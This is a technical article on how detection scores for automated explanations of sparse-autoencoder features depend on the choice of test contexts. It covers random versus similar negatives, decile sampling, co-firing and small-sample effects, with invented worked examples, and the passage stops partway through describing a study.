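# Detection scoring of feature explanations and how the choice of test examples can inflate it

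## How feature explanations are written and scored

Detection scoring grades short descriptions of a language model's internal units. One language model writes a sentence about the kind of text that activates a unit. A second model, given only this sentence, has to separate texts that activate the unit from texts that do not, and its success rate is the detection score. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what neural networks compute internally, use the method to compare their tools and discard poor explanations. The score depends on the test texts as well as the quality of the sentence, so an easy set of texts can give a high score to a sentence that describes the unit badly.

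### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a long vector of numbers, called activations. A neuron is roughly one position in this vector. Most neurons respond to several quite different kinds of text, so a short description of a neuron tends to be either vague or wrong. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

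A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the activation vector x from a much longer vector h in which nearly every entry is zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for such networks, write down the basic version, which in slightly shorter notation reads:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)  and  x̂ = Dh + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is one feature (many papers say "latent"), and its value is the feature's activation at that token. The matching column of D is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty λ‖h‖₁, which pushes most entries of h to zero. In one set of SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, with 131,000 features each, an average of 30 to 66 features were non-zero per token, depending on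 the layer. The scoring procedure works the same way for neurons, so "feature" can refer to either.

An SAE of that width on each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, produces about 5.5 million features in total, too many for people to read through. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features and their explanations, offers a search over 50 million latents and other vectors. At that scale, both writing the explanations and checking them have to be automated.

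### From stored activations to a sentence

The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues first circulated in 2024 has become the usual starting point. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, maintains it as an open-source library called Delphi. In *automating interpretability with agents* (2026), Parkhamchuk and Payne call it the current standard for labelling SAE features.

Paulo and colleagues first ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of a general text corpus, in stretches of 256 tokens, and cached the activations of every feature. In the 131,000-feature SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, on average 30% of the features in a layer activated no more than 200 times in the sample, and 15% never activated. An example configuration that EleutherAI published for Delphi skips features with fewer than 200 examples, so average scores from such a run cover only the more frequent features.

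Next, the explainer, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in the original work), receives 40 contexts of 32 tokens each in which the feature is active. Double angle brackets enclose the tokens on which the feature activates, and the activation strengths follow each context. The explainer must briefly describe what the examples have in common, without listing alternative guesses. One worked example in the prompt has three contexts with the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in brackets, and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Paulo and colleagues estimated that explaining a million features this way would have cost about $200. They expected the set-up to miss features that depend on more than 32 tokens of text, and accepted that because scoring is cheap enough to filter out the bad explanations afterwards.

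### Detection

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier and consider it good if it lets a reader sort contexts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so a yes-or-no prediction of whether it is active captures most of the variation in its activation.

An explanation that is too broad or too narrow leads to errors in sorting activating contexts from non-activating ones. EleutherAI's July 2024 blog post introducing the method illustrated both errors with a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every activating context but also many non-activating ones. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow because it covers only activating contexts but misses those with "won't". A test can catch the first error only if some of its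 non-activating contexts contain "stop", and the second only if some of its activating contexts contain "won't".

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues collected 100 contexts that activate it (positives) and 100 that do not (negatives). A context counts as positive if the feature is non-zero on at least one of its tokens. To choose the positives, they ranked the activating contexts by strength, divided the ranking into ten equal parts and took ten contexts from each, a procedure known as decile sampling. They chose the negatives at random from the non-activating contexts in the corpus.

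A second model, the scorer, then receives the explanation and five contexts at a time, in shuffled order and without any marks on the tokens. The prompt casts the scorer as a careful linguistics researcher and requires a bare list of ones and zeros as the answer, one digit per context. Two hundred contexts make 40 such batches. Ahead of the real task the prompt includes a few solved batches, one of which goes with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position":

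| Context, in short | Answer given in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | 1 |
| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington at a media day | 0 |
| Videos that are not eligible for ads | 0 |
| Byron Bell at tackle, Amini at guard | 1 |

The full answer is [1,0,0,0,1]. The first context names a tight end, so it clearly matches. The second and fourth have nothing to do with football, so a scorer can reject them without considering exactly what the explanation covers. Most random negatives are of this kind. The third and fifth both name positions other than tight end, yet the prompt labels the third 0 and the fifth 1, and nothing in the explanation justifies the difference. The 0 is probably left over from the prompt for a related test, fuzzing, where Paulo and colleagues use the same text but mark some unrelated words, making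 0 the right answer. The detection instructions also still mention "mislabeled" tokens, although detection labels no tokens. The inconsistency hardly matters for contexts about months or advertising, but for near misses it leaves the scorer without a clear example of how strictly to read an explanation.

Suppose this were a real batch, the prompt's answers were the correct labels, and the scorer returned [1,0,1,0,1]. The scorer would have identified both positives but mislabeled one of the three negatives as positive. The detection score adds up these outcomes over all the batches.

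### Simulation, fuzzing and the price of a score

Detection replaced simulation scoring, a more laborious method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for explanations of neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Researchers usually ran it only on contexts that activate the feature. EleutherAI objected that this favours broad explanations. A scorer given the explanation "the word stop" can mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation, because the test has few or no contexts in which "stop" does not activate the feature.

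In fuzzing, the scorer receives contexts with some tokens in brackets and has to decide whether the brackets mark the tokens that activate the feature. In EleutherAI's first version, seven activating contexts came from each tenth of the ranking, five with the truly active tokens marked and two with other tokens marked. Fuzzing therefore tests whether an explanation picks out the right words, while detection tests whether it picks out the right passages. An explanation can do well on one and poorly on the other. Paulo and colleagues report a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B with a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of only 0.43. Its explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". When "is needed" was in brackets, the scorer could confirm that the words fitted the explanation. Without the brackets, it had to guess which of many sentences with linking verbs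 activate the feature, and it did so poorly. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection, so detection does not simply reproduce simulation scores with less compute.

It is much cheaper, though, which goes a long way to explain why it spread. Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 features on 100 contexts each, at 2024 prices:

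| Method | Llama 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

All-at-once simulation needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models did not release. Using one of those models as the simulator therefore required the method in the last row. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still reports that detection and fuzzing use about five times fewer tokens than simulation and run about 17 times faster. The speed figure matches EleutherAI's measurements from July 2024, when simulation took about 74 seconds for five contexts and detection took about four seconds. Part of that gap came from extra software that forced the simulator's output into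 a valid format.

Because detection needs only one digit of output per context, researchers could afford to test each feature on hundreds of contexts, including weak activations, whereas simulation had usually used only a handful. Smaller open models could also do the scoring. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of detection scores for the same explanations.

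### From counts to a score

All the usual summary numbers come from four counts. Take an invented test with 100 positives and 100 negatives:

| | Scorer answers 1 | Scorer answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (feature activates) | 80 | 20 |
| Negative (feature does not activate) | 10 | 90 |

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of positives that the scorer labels as activating | 80/100 = 0.80 |
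| Specificity | Share of negatives that the scorer labels as non-activating | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of contexts labelled as activating that really are positives | 80/90 = 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.85 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) | 0.84 |

An explanation that is too narrow lowers sensitivity. One that is too broad lowers specificity and precision, but only if the test includes negatives that the explanation wrongly covers.

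The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the scorer gives each context a degree of confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. In the simplest case, the values are only ones and zeros, as in the invented test. There, a random pair is in the right order with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and tied with probability 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, the same as the balanced accuracy. Paulo and colleagues use the AUROC for scoring methods that produce a continuous number, such as the similarity between an explanation and a context according to a small embedding model, which turns texts into vectors.

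Plain accuracy, the share of all contexts that the scorer gets right, equals balanced accuracy only when there are as many positives as negatives. EleutherAI's first detection test had 50 positives and 20 negatives per feature. A scorer that ignored the explanation and answered 1 to everything would have got 50 of 70 right, for an accuracy of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.83. Its balanced accuracy would have been 0.50, which is chance, so EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy. Even on a test with equal numbers, a scorer that always answers 1 reaches an F1 of 0.67, so F1 needs a different baseline from the two accuracy measures.

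In the equal-numbers test of Paulo and colleagues, explanations for features of a 131,000-feature SAE had a median detection score of 0.74, and the middle half scored between 0.63 and 0.85.

### What the routine tools put into the test

Most researchers use a tool's existing settings instead of designing their own test. EleutherAI's documentation for Delphi version 0.1.3 gives a standard command that caches 10 million tokens, scores by detection, and logs F1 values and the four counts. The documentation does not state how many positives and negatives the test uses. An earlier edition gives these numbers in an example configuration, which matches the published design. Delphi can also look for negatives that resemble the positives, but only if the user turns this option on.

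SAEBench includes an automated interpretability test that follows the detection method but uses a much smaller sample (14 sequences per feature) and longer contexts (128 tokens). Neuronpedia's fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*, uses 200 contexts per feature and computes balanced accuracy.

| Test | Positives per feature | Negatives per feature | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, example settings by EleutherAI | 100, spread evenly over ten strength levels | 100 random | F1 and the four counts (version 0.1.3) |
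| SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues | 2 with the strongest activation, 2 drawn with probability proportional to activation | 10 random | Accuracy |
| Fuzzing score on Neuronpedia | 10 from each of ten strength levels | 100, with random tokens marked | Balanced accuracy |

None of the three is designed to select negatives that resemble the positives. They differ in how they choose positives and in the score they report. SAEBench's positives lean towards strong activations, while those of the other two cover the whole range. In SAEBench, if none of the ten random sequences activates the feature, a scorer that answers 0 for every sequence gets 10 of 14 right, or 0.71. An SAEBench value of 0.75 therefore means something quite different from a Neuronpedia value of 0.75.

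The difference matters most when researchers use the score as a cut-off. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed, to see which features recur across runs. They called a feature unstable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if one appeared in at least 95%. To compare what the two groups respond to, they generated explanations with the SAEBench pipeline and kept only those with a detection score above 0.7, to reduce noise from poor explanations. That left 1,020 explanations of unstable features and 6,547 of stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. They concluded that unstable features tend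 to respond to the surface form of words, and stable ones to how words function in a sentence.

On a test of 14 contexts, a score above 0.7 means at least ten right answers. Gerasimov and colleagues describe their test set as 2 contexts with top activation, 10 drawn in proportion to activation and 2 random ones, and call this the SAEBench default, whereas Karvonen and colleagues list 2 drawn in proportion to activation and 10 random ones. The cut-off is weak under either description, as long as the random contexts do not activate the feature. With ten random contexts, an explanation so narrow that the scorer rejects every context still passes with 10 of 14. With two random contexts, an explanation so broad that the scorer accepts every context passes with 12 of 14, or 0.86.

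## Why the choice of test examples changes the score

A detection score is an average over the contexts in the test, so the choice of contexts determines how much each kind of mistake counts. Depending on that choice, the same explanation can score almost 100% or only 50%. Some simple algebra explains the difference, and an invented feature shows how large it can get.

### The score as a weighted average

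Suppose that the negatives fall into two groups. Easy negatives have nothing to do with the explanation, like the months in *The Lord of the Rings* in the prompt about tight ends. Hard negatives resemble the activating contexts, like the line about a defensive end. If h is the share of hard negatives in the test, and c_easy and c_hard are the shares of each group that the scorer correctly rejects, then

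specificity = (1 − h) × c_easy + h × c_hard

Sensitivity splits up in the same way, by strength of activation. Let s₁ be the share of contexts that the scorer accepts in the weakest tenth of the feature's activating contexts, s₁₀ the share in the strongest tenth, and w₁ to w₁₀ the shares of the test's positives that come from each tenth. Then

sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

The feature, the explanation and the scorer fix c and s, but the tester chooses h and the weights w. With random negatives, h is the frequency of hard negatives in the corpus, often well below 1%, so c_hard barely affects the score and the errors of an overly broad explanation stay hidden. Top-activation sampling puts all the weight on s₁₀, which hides the errors of an explanation that is too narrow. Decile sampling gives every tenth a weight of 0.1. A random draw from all activating contexts would do the same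 on average, because each tenth contains the same number of contexts.

Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal numbers of positives and negatives, but not for which examples the tester picked. If a tester goes from 20 random negatives to 2,000, h and the expected specificity stay the same. If the tester instead replaces the 20 random negatives with 20 hard ones, specificity moves from roughly c_easy to c_hard, even though the number of negatives hasn't changed.

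The AUROC has the same limitation. It is an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative, so it splits into

AUROC = Σ wₖ × [(1 − h) × A(k, easy) + h × A(k, hard)]

where the sum runs over the ten tenths and A(k, easy) is the probability that a positive from tenth k ranks above an easy negative. The numbers of positives and negatives drop out of the formula, but h and the weights remain.

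Raw accuracy depends on one more choice, the share q of positives in the test:

accuracy = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × specificity

A scorer that always answers "yes" scores q, which is 71% in EleutherAI's first test (q = 5/7). Always answering "no" gives a score of 1 − q, which is also 71% in SAEBench (q = 2/7). SAEBench allows the scorer to answer "no" for every example. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which describes the SAEBench procedure in detail, the scorer returns either a list of the contexts it expects to activate the feature or the word "None".

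### A broad explanation: "the word stop"

The "stop" example goes back to a real neuron. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that the neuron activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation that covers every "stop" gets a high simulation score. EleutherAI's version of the example has "won't" in place of "can't".

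All the numbers that follow are invented. Take 100,000 ordinary contexts:

| Kind of context | Number | Feature activates | Covered by "the word stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | yes | yes |
| "stop" anywhere else | 400 | no | yes |
| no "stop" | 99,500 | no | no |

A scorer that follows the explanation exactly predicts that the feature activates in 500 contexts, but it activates in 100 of them, so the precision on ordinary text is 20%.

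Suppose a test of the broad explanation uses 100 positives and 100 random negatives. The scorer accepts all the positives. Each negative has a 0.4% chance (400 in 99,900) of containing "stop". The explanation gets a perfect score if none of the 100 negatives does, which has a probability of 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. Its expected specificity is 99.6% and its expected balanced accuracy is 99.8%.

With this scorer c_easy is 1 and c_hard is 0, so balanced accuracy is 1 − h/2:

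| Negatives | "the word stop" | "stop after don't or won't" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8% | 100% |
| Half contain "stop" | 75% | 100% |
| All contain "stop" | 50% | 100% |

The gap between the broad explanation and the correct one grows from 0.2 points to 50 points, although neither explanation has changed. The AUROC figures are the same if the scorer is equally confident about every context with "stop", because AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking.

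The 50% is no more the true score than the 99.8% is. The explanation that gets 50% covers every activating context and excludes 99.6% of the others, so it is much better than guessing. Balanced accuracies are comparable only if the tests used the same kind of negatives. Real scorers also don't follow explanations exactly. They misjudge some easy negatives and may reject some hard ones that the explanation covers, so the size of the drop in practice has to be measured in experiments, such as those with texts from similar features.

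Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, derive the general case. Let a feature activate in a share γ of all contexts, and let an explanation cover all of these plus p times as many others. If the test contains negatives at their natural frequencies and the scorer makes no mistakes of its own, then

balanced accuracy = 1 − pγ / (2(1 − γ))  and  precision = 1 / (1 + p)

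For "the word stop", γ is 0.001 and p is 4, which again gives a balanced accuracy of 99.8% and a precision of 20%. For a given p, only balanced accuracy depends on the frequency γ. An explanation that covers twice as many contexts as it should (p = 1) has a precision of 50% at any frequency, but it loses 5.6 points of balanced accuracy if the feature activates in 10% of contexts, 0.5 points at 1% and 0.05 points at 0.1%.

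Oikarinen and colleagues also checked 18 metrics on real units from vision and language models. In their "extra labels" test, they added the label of each unit's matching concept to random other inputs until it covered twice as many inputs, then counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001. Balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of units and AUROC for 59%, whereas F1 fell for 99.8%.

They recommend F1 among other metrics for this reason, but they computed it over datasets in which non-activating inputs were the majority, as they naturally are. The advice does not apply to the usual detection test, because changing the metric does not help if the sample contains no counterexamples. The explanation "the word stop" has an F1 of 33% on ordinary text. On 100 positives and 100 random negatives, the design in Delphi's example settings, its F1 is about 99.8%, because the test contains less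 than one false positive on average.

One of their comparisons changed only how they sampled inputs, keeping the metric and the units the same. In the extra labels test, correlation, the metric behind simulation scoring, fell for 99.9% of units when they sampled inputs evenly. It fell for only 60% when they used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones.

With random negatives, specificity is close to 1 for almost any explanation that names a definite topic, so balanced accuracy is about (1 + sensitivity)/2. This may be why *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a more formal language for explanations, groups detection with the metrics "akin to recall" even though it computes detection as balanced accuracy. EleutherAI acknowledged this weakness in its first post on the method, calling random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision".

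### A narrow explanation: "stop after don't"

One possible explanation of the same invented feature is "stop after don't". We assume that "don't stop" tends to activate the feature more strongly than "won't stop", and that the share of activating contexts containing "don't stop" falls evenly from 95% in the top decile to 40% in the bottom decile. The scorer accepts exactly the activating contexts that contain "don't stop". It also wrongly accepts 2% of the negatives, whether hard or easy, so its specificity is 0.98.

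| Positives taken from | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top decile | 0.95 | 96.5% |
| Top five deciles | 0.83 | 90.4% |
| All ten deciles | 0.675 | 82.8% |
| Bottom decile | 0.40 | 69.0% |

A tester who uses only the strongest activations would call this explanation nearly perfect, although it misses about a third of the contexts in which the feature activates. Raw accuracy adds further variation because it also depends on the proportion of positives in the test. With positives from all deciles, the explanation gets 76% on a test with 50 positives and 20 negatives, and 89% on one with 4 positives and 10 negatives.

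Balanced accuracy did well in the "missing labels" test by Oikarinen and colleagues, which is meant to catch narrow explanations. They removed half of a concept's labels at random, and balanced accuracy fell for 98.7% of units. But this is weak evidence that balanced accuracy would catch narrow explanations in a test on top activations, because random removal affects strong and weak activations alike. The explanation "stop after don't" misses mostly weak activations, which a test on top activations leaves out.

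Paulo and colleagues found that, for real features, sensitivity declines as activation gets weaker, and noted that scoring on only the top examples would hide this. How much the weak activations should count is somewhat debatable. EleutherAI suggested that they tend to be less related to the "true" feature the SAE recovered. If so, some misses in the lower deciles come from noise in the feature rather than from a narrow explanation. Equal weighting still measures how many of the feature's activating contexts the explanation covers.

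The two choices together can reverse a ranking. The table gives the expected balanced accuracy of both faulty explanations:

| Test | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Random negatives, positives from all deciles | 99.8% | 82.8% |
| Random negatives, positives from the top decile | 99.8% | 96.5% |
| Half the negatives contain "stop", positives from all deciles | 75% | 82.8% |
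| Half the negatives contain "stop", positives from the top decile | 75% | 96.5% |

The order flips once about 35% of the negatives contain "stop" if the positives come from all deciles, but 7% is enough if they come from the top decile. This matters beyond rankings because Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as a feedback signal for training explainers. Training against random negatives would do little to steer an explainer away from broad descriptions.

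### The effect of small test sets

The figures so far are averages over many repetitions of a test. The score from a single test on a few contexts also varies by chance. With 10 negatives, specificity can only change in steps of 0.1. One mistake on a negative lowers balanced accuracy by 5 points, and lowers raw accuracy by 7 points in a test with 14 contexts. An explanation with a true specificity of 0.9 gets all 10 negatives right 35% of the time, and one with a true specificity of 0.8 does so 11% of the time.

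The next table shows how much evidence a perfect result on the negatives provides. The third column gives the lowest true specificity at which a perfect result still happens at least 5% of the time. The last column gives the chance that at least one random negative contains "stop", the word from the invented feature.

| Random negatives per feature | Where this number occurs | Lowest specificity compatible with a perfect result | Chance of a counterexample to "the word stop" |
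|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Test described by Gerasimov and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.8% |
| 10 | SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues | 0.74 | 4% |
| 20 | First test by EleutherAI | 0.86 | 8% |
| 100 | Paulo and colleagues | 0.97 | 33% |
| 1,000 | For comparison | 0.997 | 98% |

Averaging over many features, as researchers do to compare whole SAEs, reduces the chance variation but not the error from the choice of negatives. If 1,000 features all resembled the "stop" feature, and each had a broad explanation and 10 random negatives, about 39 of the tests would include a counterexample. The average specificity would be a precise but misleading 99.6%.

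Even 100 random negatives are too few to measure the differences that matter on ordinary text. In such a test, "the word stop" produces an average of 0.4 false positives, and "stop after don't", with its 2% error rate, produces an average of 2. A single test can easily show them in the opposite order. In the 100,000 ordinary contexts, "stop after don't" produces almost 2,000 false positives and 68 correct detections, so its precision is about 3%, compared with 20% for "the word stop".

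Drawing more random negatives would help, but a tester would need about 750 for a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample to "the word stop", and about 2,500 to include ten on average. Gao and colleagues had run into the same problem with simulation scoring. They judged precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they turned to explanations made of short word patterns with wildcards, which are much cheaper to check.

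Picking hard negatives on purpose and correcting for it afterwards is more efficient. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a tester may oversample informative inputs if a correction removes the resulting bias, but they leave the design of such a test to future work. The correction could use the formula for specificity. Suppose the tester takes 50 negatives with "stop" and 50 without. The scorer accepts all of the 50 with "stop" and none of the others, so the tester estimates that c_hard is about 0 and c_easy about 1. The raw balanced accuracy is 75%. Putting the natural share of hard negatives, 0.4%, into the formula gives a specificity of 99.6%, which together with the frequency of the feature gives the precision of 20%.

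This correction brings the balanced accuracy back to 99.8%, so the tester has to report precision or c_hard itself to show how broad the explanation is. The tester also has to know how common hard negatives are in the corpus, which can be found by counting when the explanation is a single word but would take another large round of labelling for an explanation such as "text with a sarcastic tone".

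### Why larger dictionaries make it worse

If the number of active features per token stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows, the average feature becomes rarer. With 50 active features per token, the average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,000 features and on 0.04% in one of 131,000. In a dictionary of 16 million, the size of the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, the figure would be 0.0003%. Paulo and colleagues report that most of their features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. They conclude that random negatives cannot show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a particular context, because the token is unlikely to appear in them.

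Growing the dictionary also causes feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace a single one. Suppose ten features, each active in 0.01% of contexts, replace the invented "stop" feature, and the explainer still writes "the word stop" for each. Each explanation's precision falls from 20% to 2%, but its expected balanced accuracy on random negatives falls by less than 0.05 percentage points and still rounds to 99.8%. Gao and colleagues expected this, writing that the failure "becomes more severe" as features get sparser and more specific.

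Explainers and human annotators give the same description to many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) cites existing annotations in which 101 features share the explanation "plural nouns". If these features were equally common and never active in the same context, the explanation's precision could not exceed 1% for any of them. The paper proposes dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the explanation, which requires no further calls to a model. The adjustment is crude, because it would also lower the score of a correct description shared by two features that respond to nearly the same texts.

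Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more features get higher scores. But they tested the explanations on random negatives, where even a tenfold loss of precision, as in the "stop" example, would barely lower the score. The higher scores therefore don't show whether a larger SAE's explanations distinguish between its similar features.

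## Tests with texts taken from similar features

Random negatives seldom include texts that show an explanation is too broad, so a tester has to look for them. Other features of the same SAE are a convenient source. For example, one feature might activate on "stop" after "don't" and another on "stop" in the names of bus stops. If the first feature is explained as "the word stop", texts that activate the second are counterexamples.

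### Neighbours by decoder direction

The usual measure of similarity between features i and j is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

cos(i, j) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ × ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity between two features' directions is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The tester ranks all other features by their similarity to the tested feature and uses contexts that activate the top-ranked ones, the neighbours, as negatives. This requires only the SAE's weights and the activations already in the cache.

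Feature splitting is one reason to expect neighbouring features to activate on similar texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a toy case in which a small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger SAE has nine features, one for each combination, because a blue square then needs one active feature instead of two. Suppose that the colour and shape directions are all perpendicular and of equal length, and that each combined direction is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction. "Blue square" then has a cosine of 0.5 with "blue circle" and "red square", and 0 with "red circle". If the explainer describes the "blue square" feature as "blue things", testing the explanation on blue circles will reveal the mistake, but testing it on red circles will not.

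A high cosine similarity between two features' decoder directions is only indirect evidence that they activate on similar texts, because the SAE's encoder determines which texts activate a feature. The same cosine can also mean different things in different SAEs. Leask and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B to decide whether a feature of a larger SAE largely repeated one from a smaller SAE, so a cosine of 0.5 would count as a match only for Gemma 2 2B.

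In an appendix on adversarial examples, Paulo and colleagues suggest taking negatives from a feature's decoder neighbours, though they offer this only as a possible approach. Random negatives rarely contain the token in question, so they can't show whether its surroundings matter. Texts from a neighbour that arose from feature splitting may well contain the same token in different surroundings.

The same appendix cites earlier work as showing that many explanations fail to distinguish between very similar features. One of the works cited, a September 2024 post by the interpretability company Goodfire titled *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, is more positive. Goodfire chose similar features by comparing their written labels, not their decoder directions. A model received one feature's label and four contexts, and had to pick the one context that came from that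 feature over three distractors. After ten rounds per feature, Goodfire concluded that its labels could distinguish even similar features. Both findings could be right if the labels work on average but fail for a sizeable minority of features. Goodfire's task is also easier than detection in one respect, because the model only has to pick the best fit among four contexts, not decide whether a single context fits well enough.

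### EleutherAI's neighbour test

In July 2024, EleutherAI ran a detection test with negatives taken from similar features. For each feature, it found the ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity between decoder vectors and used the ten contexts that activate each neighbour most strongly as negatives. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. It rose again when EleutherAI used more distant neighbours.

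A balanced accuracy of 50% means that the scorer accepts the neighbours' contexts as often as the feature's own. Changing the negatives should leave sensitivity about the same, so the whole loss must come from specificity. A 30-point fall in balanced accuracy then means a 60-point fall in specificity, for example from 90% to 30% with sensitivity at 70%.

The test was harsh for reasons that have little to do with the explanations. The negatives were the contexts where neighbouring features activated most strongly, which are presumably their most typical ones, whereas positives in EleutherAI's detection test come from all ten strength levels. If an explanation is somewhat vague, a neighbour's strongest context can easily seem to match it better than one of the feature's own weak contexts.

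EleutherAI concluded that the explanations were not precise enough to separate similar contexts, but added that "this isn't entirely the scorer's fault". Similar features often activate on the same text, and EleutherAI had not removed these shared texts from the test. Some texts labeled as negatives therefore did activate the feature, and the scorer lost points for accepting them.

This overlap, or co-firing, is more common in whole contexts than at single tokens, because two features that never activate on the same token can still activate in the same context.

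### How co-firing lowers the score of a correct explanation

Let m be the share of supposed negatives that in fact activate the feature, and suppose that the scorer accepts these as often as it accepts other positives. With s for sensitivity and c for the specificity on true negatives,

measured specificity = (1 − m) × c + m × (1 − s)

Averaging this with s gives

measured balanced accuracy = ½ + (1 − m) × (b − ½)

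where b is the balanced accuracy with correct labels. Co-firing thus shrinks the distance from chance by the factor 1 − m. The same formula holds for AUROC, because a mislabelled negative ranks below a positive only half the time.

| Share of negatives that activate the feature | Perfect explanation | Explanation with b = 90% | Explanation with b = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
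| 10% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 55% | 54% | 53% |

Co-firing alone probably doesn't explain EleutherAI's result. By the formula, about 90% of the negatives would have to activate the feature to lower an explanation's score from 80% to 53%. The formula may underestimate the effect of co-firing, since the neighbours' strongest contexts could be unusually easy to accept. But even if the scorer accepted every mislabelled context, two thirds of the negatives would have to be mislabelled to lower the score of an explanation with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 to chance. Unless the overlap was that large, the scorer must also have wrongly accepted many contexts that didn't activate the feature. EleutherAI left measuring the overlap to future work.

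Co-firing can also make a wrong explanation score higher than a correct one. Suppose a feature activates on mentions of cats, and the test takes its negatives from a similar feature that activates on mentions of dogs. Suppose also that 10% of the cat contexts mention dogs and half of the dog contexts in the test mention cats. The correct explanation, "cats", has a sensitivity of 100% and a measured specificity of 50%, for an average of 75%. The wrong explanation, "cats, but only where no dogs appear", misses 10% of the positives but rejects all the dog contexts, so it averages 95%. A researcher who used this test to choose between explanations, or to train an explainer, would reward explanations for adding false exceptions.

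### Hard negatives that do not activate the feature

The obvious fix is to use the cached activations to drop every context in which the feature itself is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a "discrimination score" that does this. The paper picks neighbouring features by how much their activating texts overlap with the feature's own (the number of shared texts divided by the number that activate either feature). Each test pair has one text that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge, given the feature's explanation, rates the first text as more likely to activate the feature. An explanation that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

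Using only texts that activate one of the two features removes the co-firing problem, but it can leave an unusual sample. If two features each activate on 1,000 texts and the overlap measure is 0.9, they share about 947 texts, which leaves 53 per feature for the comparison. In many of these, one feature could be barely active and the other just below the threshold for activating. The paper proposes the score but does not run it on a language model judge.

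Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a detection test with filtered negatives. The paper is mainly about how a few extremely large activation values distort other measures of SAE quality, and detection is a side check. They trained a standard SAE on the middle layer of each of eight models, and a second "bypass" SAE on the same activations after removing the single direction along which they vary most. From each SAE they took the 100 features whose removal most damages the model's predictions, and 100 randomly chosen active features.

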